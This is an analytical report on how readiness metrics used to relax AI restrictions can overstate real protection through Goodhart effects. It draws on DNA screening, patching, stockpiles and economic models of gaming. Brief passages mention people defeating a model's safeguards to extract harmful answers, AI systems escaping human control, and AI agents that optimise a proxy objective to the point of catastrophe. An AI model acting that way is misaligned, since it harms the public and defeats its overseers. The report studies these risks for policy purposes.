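# Goodhart effects in defensive readiness metrics used to relax AI restrictions

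## Background: restricting AI first and relaxing when defences are ready

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with building a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, and relax the restrictions once society has prepared its defences. Somebody would have to judge when the defences are good enough, and would probably rely on numbers to do so. A readiness metric is a number that people take to show how well society can withstand a given misuse of AI. A trigger is a rule that relaxes a restriction once a readiness metric reaches a stated level. Triggers are vulnerable to Goodhart effects, which economists and social scientists have known about for half a century. A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure becomes a worse guide to the thing it stands for because decisions depend on it, as tends to happen. The worst result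 here would be a false release, in which a restriction is relaxed while real protection is still below the level the rule exists to secure.

### Why hold a capability back for a time

Defenders tend to move slowly. A water company may run software that nobody can replace within a year, and a vaccine plant can take longer than that to build. AI capabilities, by contrast, quickly become cheap. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. It also cites a claim by another company, Mosaic, two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 took.

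In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that it is much easier for a government to watch the most advanced AI systems than to keep one particular ability out of reach. The frontier gets more expensive every year, so a government watching it can concentrate on a small number of very large computing clusters. The first system that can help a novice create smallpox in a garage, for example, may also be very expensive, but she says it is often only a couple of years before an equivalent runs on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to worry about anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

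Toner therefore rejects permanent denial of access and proposes using the delay to prepare. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited window in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still put defences in place. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best models before attackers have them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She adds that the list is only a sketch and that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of equivalent models, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming.

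She doesn't promise that it will work. The buffer may be too short, critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul, or a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

If a capability will spread within a few years whatever its first developer does, the designers of a trigger can't simply keep the restriction in place until the metric reaches its threshold, because the buffer may run out first. A strict trigger can also do harm by prolonging restrictions on legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that filtering virology out of a model's answers may hinder students and scientists who work against disease as well as bioterrorists. A rule can therefore fail by relaxing too early or too late, and pressure to avoid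 relaxing too late adds to the risk of relaxing too early.

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. They contrast it with interventions that change what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them. Adaptation can act at several points. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails and get into a company's files. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping staff contact details out of reach. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, through staff training or warnings on suspicious messages. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for instance because the company has kept some false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones.

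Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release their most advanced systems in stages to give society time to adapt. They also recommend that society use that time to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, implement them and measure whether they work. That last step would produce readiness metrics, but neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues propose making release depend on them.

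*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a similar proposal for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall. It proposes tiers of openness, in proportion to how safe a developer can show a model to be. For riskier models, it suggests what is now commonly called gated access, the release of a model or capability only to vetted users. Some developers also handled their strongest systems this way in 2026. The paper calls for societal preparedness to advance alongside openness, but it sets no metric for preparedness, and its test for release is based on the model and its risks. The kind of trigger discussed in this report would make the release rule itself depend on the state of society's defences.

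### Conditions for relaxing a restriction

The fullest treatment of such rules so far is a workshop paper by Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He considers a hypothetical treaty between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. This is quite different from a company deciding whether to release a model, but the structure is the same. Under the treaty, the cap rises once someone establishes that a "relaxation condition" holds. This report calls such a condition a trigger when it depends on a metric.

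Finke looked for precedents in existing agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None of them specifies criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly contain rules for a state that wants to leave early.

He then proposes four desiderata for a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: the condition holds only when the signatories have adequately dealt with the risks.
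- Verifiability: everyone can tell, from evidence that all signatories trust, whether the condition holds.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state that changes its mind about the risks keeps a plausible way out.
- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier agreement.

He ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Four of the conditions he grades are enough to show the pattern.

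| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

These are Finke's own qualitative judgements. He uses "preparedness" to cover safety research on AI models as well as society's resilience to cyberattacks and economic upheaval, and he calls the best way of determining it an open problem. The high mark for preparedness therefore seems to apply to the idea of waiting until defences are ready, rather than to any particular way of measuring readiness. Finke also observes that verifiability generally comes at the expense of accuracy. A narrow count, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen their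 orders, would presumably score above "medium" on verifiability and below "high" on accuracy.

One of his examples, about an AI system's own safeguards, shows how much a test result can depend on who does the testing. In a closed trial, testers with a good incentive to succeed spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later challenge, open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A trigger that required "no tester succeeds on all ten" would have relaxed the restriction after the closed trial, and that decision would have looked like a mistake within a week of the open challenge starting.

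Finke also expects companies with a financial stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into satisfying the condition, whether or not doing so serves its purpose. Other actors might work to keep the restriction in place even after safe development had become possible, and if the condition required an absence of incidents, they could even stage some. He bases these expectations on incentives and gives no data on how strong the effect would be. He recommends postponing the choice of relaxation conditions by adopting a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out what they should be.

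### What three common metrics count

Three metrics recur whenever people discuss readiness for AI misuse. They happen to fall one each under avoidance, defence and remedy.

The first metric is the share of DNA synthesis providers that have a screening procedure. These companies make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. Screening means comparing each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and, in many schemes, checking who the customer is. The metric is a proxy for how hard it would be for an attacker to buy the genetic material for a pathogen.

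Patch compliance is the cybersecurity counterpart. Software makers issue patches to fix security flaws, and an organisation's compliance rate is the proportion of its systems, or of its known flaws, that it has patched by a deadline. People read the rate as a sign of how hard the organisation would be to break into.

Countermeasure stockpiles are stores of vaccines, antibiotics, masks and similar supplies. The metric is the number of items in stock, usually compared with a target. It is a proxy for the number of people the supplies would protect in an outbreak, which also depends on whether the items still work, suit the pathogen and reach people in time.

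Each figure depends on its metric definition, which specifies what to count, over which denominator, by whom and against which threshold. Ninety per cent of DNA providers could mean 90% of companies or 90% of orders. If one large company fills half the orders and doesn't screen, at most half the orders are screened, even if 90% of companies screen.

All three metrics mostly measure coverage, the share of providers, systems or people that have a defence in place. Effectiveness is a separate matter: how often the defence works where it is in place. Suppose that 90% of providers screen, that their screening catches 60% of dangerous orders, and that attackers spread their attempts evenly over all providers. The share of attempts that screening stops is then

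0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%.

Of the 46% of attempts that aren't stopped, 10 points go to providers that don't screen and 36 points get past screening that fails. Even if every provider screened, only 60% of attempts would be stopped. Suppose another 5% of providers adopt a screening procedure that catches nothing. Coverage rises from 90% to 95%, but the share of attempts stopped stays at 54%. This is an example of gaming, which means raising the metric without raising true protection, either through false reports or, as here, by choosing the easiest steps that count.

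True protection is how much the defences would reduce harm if a capable attacker tried to cause it. Nobody can observe this directly in advance. The 54% is only a rough proxy, and it overstates protection because it is calculated as if attempts were spread evenly, whereas an attacker who knows which providers don't screen will order from one of them.

### Attempts to measure a society's resilience

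A trigger for a whole country would need more than three numbers. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to organise them. It adapts a method from research on disasters and infrastructure, in which the assessor defines qualities that nobody can observe directly, then picks measurable indicators as proxies for each. The framework has three such qualities. Vulnerability covers background conditions that predispose a society to harm, such as dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, and its indicators include patch adoption rates and medical countermeasure stockpiles. Adaptive capacity consists of policies that reduce the risk over the longer term, and its indicators include screening of synthetic DNA purchases.

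Gandhi and colleagues want the results to inform deployment decisions, though they do not propose a trigger. They suggest that an AI system with some offensive cyber ability may need less priority as a risk in a country that is meaningfully resilient to cyberattacks. That position is fairly close to a formal threshold. They also warn that the framework describes only one moment, that nobody knows how much weight each indicator deserves, and that the framework should be only a preliminary input.

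Their trial run on Australia supports these warnings. One international index placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. A health security index ranked Australia second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, even though, according to the same index, the country did not require anyone to screen synthetic DNA before sale. A trigger based on the rankings might have relaxed AI restrictions while one based on the underlying practices kept them in place. Gandhi and colleagues also had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable scores for other countries, so they could list areas for improvement but could not say whether Australia was ready.

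The wider evidence on defences is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes current efforts at resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature, but others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. For most measures, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that they work in an AI context. Their examples, which include DNA screening, regular checks for software weaknesses and medical stockpiles, come from experience with threats that did not involve AI. An official working out the sum above can often find the coverage figure, but can do little better than guess the figure for effectiveness against an attacker with AI help.

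### Goodhart's law and the argument from it

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. He was referring to the relation between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, which had looked dependable until policymakers tried to use it to guide policy. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. His examples included school test scores and crime statistics. The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good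 measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

Goodhart's law does not require cheating, and nobody had to falsify a monetary statistic for Goodhart's regularity to fail. Campbell's version covers both dishonest figures and honest effort that goes into the wrong things, as when a teacher drills pupils for the test. Later writers have separated the law into variants with different causes. As a slogan, the law does not specify how much of its value a given measure loses. If the measure is a trigger for relaxing restrictions, the size of that loss decides whether the scheme is workable.

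Applied to readiness metrics, the worry comes down to four premises, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. People can see readiness only through proxies. The useful evidence sets a proxy beside what actually happened: covert test orders sent to DNA providers, patching records next to records of break-ins, stockpiles and preparedness scores next to the emergencies that followed.

2. A trigger attaches large stakes to the proxy. Theory can show how a measure should behave as the stakes rise. The release decisions that AI developers and governments took in 2026 are the place to look for what release depends on in practice, and whether readiness numbers carry any weight in it.

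3. Some of those who gain from release, or from its delay, can influence the metric. Evidence comes from other fields in which parties with a stake do the measuring, above all from field studies that include a back-check, an independent repeat of a measurement made to catch false reports. Case histories in which officials used a readiness figure to withdraw a protection bear on this premise too.

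4. The gap between the metric and true protection stays hidden until an attack. Emergencies can show how late a gap came to light. Live tests count against the premise, since a covert test can expose a weakness before an attacker does, so its truth depends a good deal on how often anyone runs such tests and whether they publish the results.

The first premise can be true without the other two. In the screening example, the 54% falls short of the 90% even though there is no trigger and nobody is trying to mislead anyone. A careful regulator could correct for a fixed gap like this by setting a higher threshold or by also measuring effectiveness. The second and third premises add that the gap widens because the decision depends on the number, which is harder to correct for. Evidence of a gap is therefore not enough to show a Goodhart effect, and a study that finds screening or patching to be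 weaker than reported will often support only the first premise.

Direct evidence on the full argument is scarce because the scheme is still mostly a proposal. Finke gave preparedness a low mark for precedent and found no treaty with criteria for ending it once it had succeeded. There is also no series of past triggers in which to count false releases. The available evidence comes from the same defences operating without a trigger, or from other fields where people attached high stakes to a readiness number. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on how closely the incentives match.

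## What theory predicts when a score triggers release

A trigger is simple enough that people can work out on paper how it might fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cares about a goal she can't observe, so she permits any state of the world in which a metric M is at least some threshold c. That rule is a trigger if the goal is true protection and she is permitting release. They distinguish four ways a Goodhart effect can arise: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

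### Four ways for a readiness metric to fail

A regressional failure comes from ordinary error, because selecting for high readings also selects for readings that err on the high side. Suppose a survey puts the share of DNA providers that screen at 95%, the highest figure in ten years. Some of the rise is probably real, but the sample probably also happened to include more screening companies than usual, so the true share is likely lower. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable whenever a metric is inexact, even if its errors average out to zero.

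Extremal failures happen when the metric reaches values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been an approximation that fitted only the middle of the range, or conditions may differ at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. In cybersecurity, records from organisations that patch between 40% and 70% of their systems might show break-ins falling steadily as the patching rate rises. At 98%, the remaining systems may be old industrial controllers that nobody can patch, and an attacker needs only one of them to break in.

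In a causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the score and readiness. Countries with large medical stockpiles may tend to have well-run health services, which both buy supplies and know how to distribute them. A government that buys masks to reach a threshold gets the masks but not the distribution system, so the size of its stockpile no longer indicates whether it can distribute supplies.

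Adversarial failures involve another party with a different goal. An AI developer that wants a restriction lifted could pay for screening software at several hundred tiny DNA suppliers that fill almost no orders, and the share of providers that screen would jump. Manheim and Garrabrant connect cases like this with Campbell's law and distinguish them from the "cobra effect", in which the regulator creates the motive by rewarding the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A trigger is open to both problems because some parties already have a stake in release and can see from the trigger which number to move.

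Regressional and extremal failures can occur even if nobody outside the regulator's office knows the trigger exists, but causal and adversarial failures require somebody to act on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats regressional failure as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it sets in abruptly.

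### A trigger at 70 points

As a numerical example of the regressional case, suppose true protection R, on some scale, is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The metric is M = R + error, where the error is independent of R and has mean zero and standard deviation 10. The rule is meant to secure protection of 70 and triggers release when M reaches 70.

Half of the variation in M comes from R and half from error, so the best estimate of R moves half as far from its mean as the metric does:

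expected R = 50 + ½ × (70 − 50) = 60.

The remaining uncertainty around this estimate of 60 has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Protection of 70 is 1.4 standard deviations higher, so the chance that R is 70 or more is about 8%. About 92% of releases at that reading are therefore false releases, even though the metric is unbiased and nobody has manipulated it.

If interested parties add 10 points to M without anyone noticing, a reading of 70 corresponds to an honest reading of 60. Expected R drops to 55, and the chance that R is 70 or more falls to about 2%. Release also becomes more frequent, rising from 8% of the time to about 24%, because the honest reading needs to reach only 60 instead of 70.

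A regulator who knew all these figures could fix the honest case by raising the threshold to 90, where expected protection is 70. But a stricter threshold doesn't change the share of the apparent improvement that is real; only a more accurate metric raises it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives the same share, the square of the correlation between metric and goal, for someone who picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. Here the correlation is about 0.71, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

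### Checking until the line is crossed

Officials would be unlikely to stop measuring readiness after one low score. If they measure it every month and release at the first reading of 70, false release becomes much more likely, even though the metric is no worse.

If a society's true protection stays at 50, a single reading has about a 2.3% chance of reaching 70. With twelve monthly readings, each with a fresh error, the chance that at least one reaches 70 is 1 − 0.977¹², or about 24%. Over five years it is about 75%. Averaged over all the levels of protection in the example, the chance of a false release is about 6% with one check and about 35% with twelve. The chance rises with more checks because one reading that reaches 70 triggers release, no matter how many others fall short. An open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so a lower reading the next month doesn't help.

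*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a closely related problem, in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated. With three options of equal true value and normally distributed errors, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This gap shrinks when the true values differ, though more slowly than the paper reported. When the true values are one unit apart, the gap is 0.54 rather than 0.22, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

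Twelve readings of an unchanged society are like twelve options of equal value. The highest overstates protection by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 16 points in the example. The curse also applies to the choice of metric. If a developer puts forward the highest of three equally noisy readiness metrics, that choice alone adds an average of 8.5 points to the score.

The harm comes from acting on the highest reading and ignoring the rest, not from measuring often. The average of twelve readings has an error of only about 3 points, so a society whose true score is 50 would almost never average 70. If the error is always the same, as when a register leaves out the same unscreened suppliers every month, repeated measurement adds little risk, but averaging doesn't help either.

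Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull a high estimate back towards what is normal for similar cases. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that their analysis is hierarchical, meaning it uses a group of similar cases to estimate how strong the pull should be. A company choosing among investment projects may have dozens of past projects to learn from. But no society has had its readiness for AI misuse scored and then tested, so an official would have to guess how far to pull the score back.

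### Errors with thin and heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely far from zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines what happens when errors are far from zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, and look at the correlation between metric and goal among only the highest metric readings. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further doesn't advance the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

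When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation among the top readings falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. Suppose instead that the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes huge errors rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. As the threshold rises, the expected goal then improves at first but eventually falls back to its value without selection. This second case seems more worrying for readiness because protection has an upper limit, which is stopping every attack, and readings far above that limit can only come from error.

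To see the mechanism in a cruder example on the same scale, suppose the metric is exactly right 99% of the time, but in the other 1% of cases a database fault makes it read 100 regardless of true protection. Raising the threshold, which worked for normally distributed errors, now makes releases less reliable. True protection reaches 70 in about 2.3% of cases, so with a threshold of 70 roughly 30% of releases are false. True protection reaches 80 far less often, so at that threshold the fault causes about 88% of releases. At 90 it causes nearly all of them, and average protection at release is back to about 50. Yet the correlation between metric and protection is 0.89, well above the 0.71 of the normal example.

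El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half of readings can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A trigger that an unprepared society would rarely reach by chance is very selective in this sense. They caution that their simulations don't prove anything about real metrics, and the proofs for the cases described here assume that the discrepancy between metric and goal is independent of the goal.

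*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that last assumption. It adds a "benign" outcome, in which the metric stops being informative at the top but the goal still rises towards its maximum. Normal errors lead to this outcome even if they are correlated with the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error does. But the paper also constructs a case in which the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal, and the expected goal falls to zero as the metric rises. It falls faster when the error has a somewhat thinner tail. Thin tails are therefore less of a safeguard if exaggeration is greatest where protection is worst, for instance if the DNA suppliers with the weakest screening submit the most flattering reports.

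### Effort moves to whatever counts

The statistical models take the metric's error as given, while in economic models people choose how large it is.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer and a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure and reward. The worker enjoys working up to a point and will divide that much effort however the employer likes, but she needs an incentive to do more. In their main example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is courteous and attentive, and the job is worthless if he completely neglects courtesy and attentiveness. Their first proposition is that the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort to speed.

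At a DNA supplier, the measured task might be running orders through screening software, and the unmeasured task following up on the orders it flags. Suppose staff willingly spend ten hours a week on biosecurity, split evenly between the two tasks, and protection is the product of the hours spent on each, 5 × 5 = 25. If the supplier then earns a reward for each order it screens, staff may spend twelve hours a week, all on screening. Total effort rises and the metric more than doubles, but protection falls to 12 × 0 = 0. Measuring screening more accurately wouldn't help, because the figure is already correct.

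The result is this stark because effort spent on one task substitutes perfectly for effort on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a general formula for the best reward on the measured task when nobody can measure the other one:

reward = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more measured and unmeasured effort. The C terms describe how the cost of effort changes, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The most important term is C₁₂, which is positive if work on the measured task raises the cost of effort on the other task. In that case, the best reward shrinks and can even turn negative. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best reward grows. Good screening software that also speeds up follow-up would be an example.

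The fixed price works because the builder does decent work without a bonus, an assumption that transfers poorly to AI. It may hold for a public health agency, but a developer waiting for release has much less reason to spend money on other people's defences unless a trigger rewards it. Without that trigger, the developer may spend nothing on them rather than spend more evenly.

### Higher stakes and a muddier signal

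A trigger also changes what a regulator can learn from the number. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in two hidden traits. Their natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability is how easily they can push the action higher. An observer sees only the final action. They show that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

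Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, has a simple version in which the observed score is

score = natural action + m × β × gaming ability,

where β is how strongly the decision depends on the score and m is how manipulable the score is in general. Let natural action and gaming ability be unrelated and equally variable, and set m to 1. When nothing depends on the score, all of its variation reflects natural action. At β = 0.5 the share is 80%, at β = 1 it is 50%, and at β = 2 only 20%. If everybody inflated the score by the same known amount, the regulator could subtract it. Information is lost because some inflate more than others and she can't tell who.

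Frankel and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should commit to relying on the score less than the data seem to justify. In one of their illustrations, a decision-maker who keeps refitting the rule to the latest data settles on a weight of β = 0.7 for the score, while the best weight is 0.6. At 0.6, people manipulate the score less, so the weight that best fits the new data rises to 0.75. The regulator has to resist raising the weight, probably while developers cite the same data to argue that she is too cautious.

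In the model, manipulation produces nothing of value and the decision responds smoothly to the score. A trigger, by contrast, changes the decision only at a threshold. If the threshold is 70, an extra point matters at 69 but not at 50, so the incentive to game the score is likely to be concentrated just below the threshold. Frankel and Kartik also find that letting a new audience observe an action can make it less informative to those who already observed it. Health officials who use a stockpile count to plan for outbreaks could find it less reliable once AI regulators start using it too.

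*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models a decision-maker who watches a signal over time and chooses when to stop, while a bad partner can imitate a good one. A more precise signal can leave the decision-maker worse off, because it strengthens the bad partner's incentive to imitate until the signal carries little information. Having fewer opportunities to stop can make her better off. The arithmetic on monthly checks also favored fewer opportunities, but because of luck rather than the other side's response to being watched.

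### Setting a test that people will falsify

*Test Design under Falsification* (2022), by the economists Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta, assumes that an agent can falsify its score, though doing so has some downside for the agent. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) describes the order of moves in their model. The designer announces a test, and the agent, who has a natural score, decides what falsified score to submit. The test converts the submitted score into a signal, and a separate decision-maker sees the signal and decides.

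Perez-Richet and Skreta's best test doesn't try to prevent falsification. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), the designer sets the pass mark above the level that really qualifies, so even a qualified agent has to make an effort to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification".

Suppose, for example, that protection of 70 is enough for release, that faking costs a developer 1 unit per point, and that release is worth 10 units to it. If the pass mark is 70, a developer with a natural score as low as 60 can fake its way through. If the pass mark is 80, a developer needs a natural score of at least 70, because faking more than 10 points would cost more than release is worth. The higher pass mark makes every release correct, even though many of the passing scores are faked.

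Raising the pass mark works only if the designer knows what faking costs and what release is worth, and if the scale goes high enough. If release is worth 40 units, the pass mark has to rise to 110, but a metric such as the share of providers that screen stops at 100%. High stakes can therefore make the required pass mark unreachable even when the designer understands the incentives perfectly, and the revenue from a frontier AI system could easily be large compared with the cost of signing up some more DNA suppliers.

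*Score-based mechanisms* contrasts such tests with rules that give the agent no reason to falsify. In the same example, with release worth 10 units, the chance of release could rise by 10 percentage points with each point scored between 70 and 80. Faking a point would then bring no net gain. Such a rule spares honest parties from spending resources on faking, but it turns some qualified applicants away, and a government may not want to decide by lottery.

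### When a target does no harm, or helps

Under these models, some targets can still work, most clearly when raising the metric itself improves protection. Installing a patch closes the flaw it was written for, so a drive to raise the patch rate should make systems harder to break into, even if managers care only about the rate. The benefit may be small if staff patch the least important machines first. Even so, this differs from the stockpile example, where the number of masks had mostly indicated a working distribution system, which buying more masks does not change.

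If announcing the 70-point trigger leads to real work worth 15 points and undetected gaming worth 5, average protection rises from 50 to 65 and the average reading from 50 to 70. At a reading of 70, expected protection is 65, and the chance that protection is 70 or more is about 24%, three times the chance when the trigger prompts neither work nor gaming. The metric overstates protection, and most releases still happen with protection below 70, but society is much better defended than without the trigger. A trigger can therefore create both a Goodhart effect and a useful incentive, and whether it is a good idea depends on how much harm early release does.

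Targets are also safer if faking costs more than improving. Economists have a precise version of this, the single-crossing condition, under which those with higher true quality can raise their score at lower extra cost. Frankel and Kartik note that when it holds, and there is no hidden variation in gaming ability, people may still push up their scores, but the regulator can infer true quality from them exactly. A technical test in which a supplier must stop hidden dangerous orders may come close to meeting the condition, because a supplier with good screening can pass at lower cost than one without. A questionnaire doesn't come close, because ticking "yes" costs every supplier the same.

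A signal can still be useful when cheating is possible. In *Waiting for Fake News* (2023), a decision-maker who initially favours a safe option waits for news that supports a risky one, and the person supplying the news may have fabricated it. In equilibrium, favourable news is still informative enough that she takes the risk. She is sometimes wrong, but given the evidence she has, ignoring the news would be worse.

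The effect of targeting a metric also depends on how hard people work to raise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a "Goldilocks' law" for AI agents that pursue a proxy for what their designers want. A capable enough agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the real goal. But however little information the designers can pass on, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs as long as the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A health ministry working towards a stockpile target has far less power over the world than the theorem's agent, so the catastrophe result seems a poor guide to triggers. The result for constrained agents is more encouraging, though it proves that a suitable proxy exists without identifying one.

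The most important statistical condition is that errors have thin tails. If the error is normal and independent of protection, the regulator loses a predictable part of the apparent gain. This condition looks doubtful for readiness metrics, because many of the errors that matter come from one assumption that fails everywhere at once. For example, every provider may use the same screening list with the same gap in it, or every hospital may count on the same supplier. Such errors don't cancel out when the metric includes more providers or hospitals.

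### How large is the effect?

In all these models, the metric tends to overstate protection at the moment of release, except under fairly special conditions. The models don't give the size of the overstatement, which in the 70-point example depends on how noisy the metric is and how far people can inflate it.

| Standard deviation of the error | Expected protection at a reading of 70 | Chance it is really 70 or more | Expected protection if 10 points are gaming | Chance it is really 70 or more |
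|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 19% | 58 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 60 | 8% | 55 | 2% |
| 20 | 54 | 4% | 52 | 2% |

Gaming does the most damage when the metric is most accurate. If gaming adds ten points to the score without the regulator's knowledge, expected protection falls by 8 when the measurement error is 5, but by only 2 when the error is 20, because the regulator had little reason to trust the noisier score. More accurate measurement is therefore worth much less without a check on manipulation.

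Nobody knows which row describes a real readiness metric. Estimating the error would require comparing readings with true protection, which can't be observed until an attack. The models take as inputs how hard readings are to fake, how widely gaming ability varies, and how much helpful work a target induces. The heavy-tail results depend on rare, large errors, and a short record may contain none. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice, and they leave malicious actors out of their model.

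Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that when training general-purpose AI systems, nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. They also argue that the strong version of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the conditions for a milder outcome are narrow. The first claim applies fairly well to release triggers. The second depends on an optimiser that searches a vast space, whereas those in a position to influence a readiness score are a few ministries, suppliers and companies with limited time and money. Field evidence on manipulation is needed to establish how hard they push and how far the score moves when they do.

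## Live tests of DNA synthesis screening

Researchers can test DNA synthesis screening by ordering DNA that should be flagged and seeing whether the company ships it. In 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Biosecurity writers have for years cited an estimate that companies with about 80% of the market screen their orders. The two figures are compatible because a company can screen an order and still ship it.

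### What it means to screen

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes the usual screening procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If an ordered sequence matches a dangerous one, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Making enquiries costs suppliers more than comparing sequences. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, free tools can check thousands of DNA letters a second. Vetting a customer costs about $14 when a person does it and a little over $1 with help from AI, while a typical gene-length order sells for $70 to $210. The difference in cost between checking sequences and vetting customers gives suppliers a further reason to skimp on the follow-up, as in the earlier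 example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

Suppliers also screen against different databases because no government has issued a detailed enough standard, so two companies that both screen orders can flag different ones.

"The share of providers that screen" could mean the share that have signed a pledge, that run screening software, that follow up on its alerts, or that refuse an order when the customer's answers are poor. In a hypothetical industry of 100 companies where 90 have signed, 80 run the software, 50 follow up and 40 refuse, the score could range from 40% to 90% depending on the definition. Only a refusal prevents the DNA from being shipped, although an alert that reaches the police may stop the buyer later.

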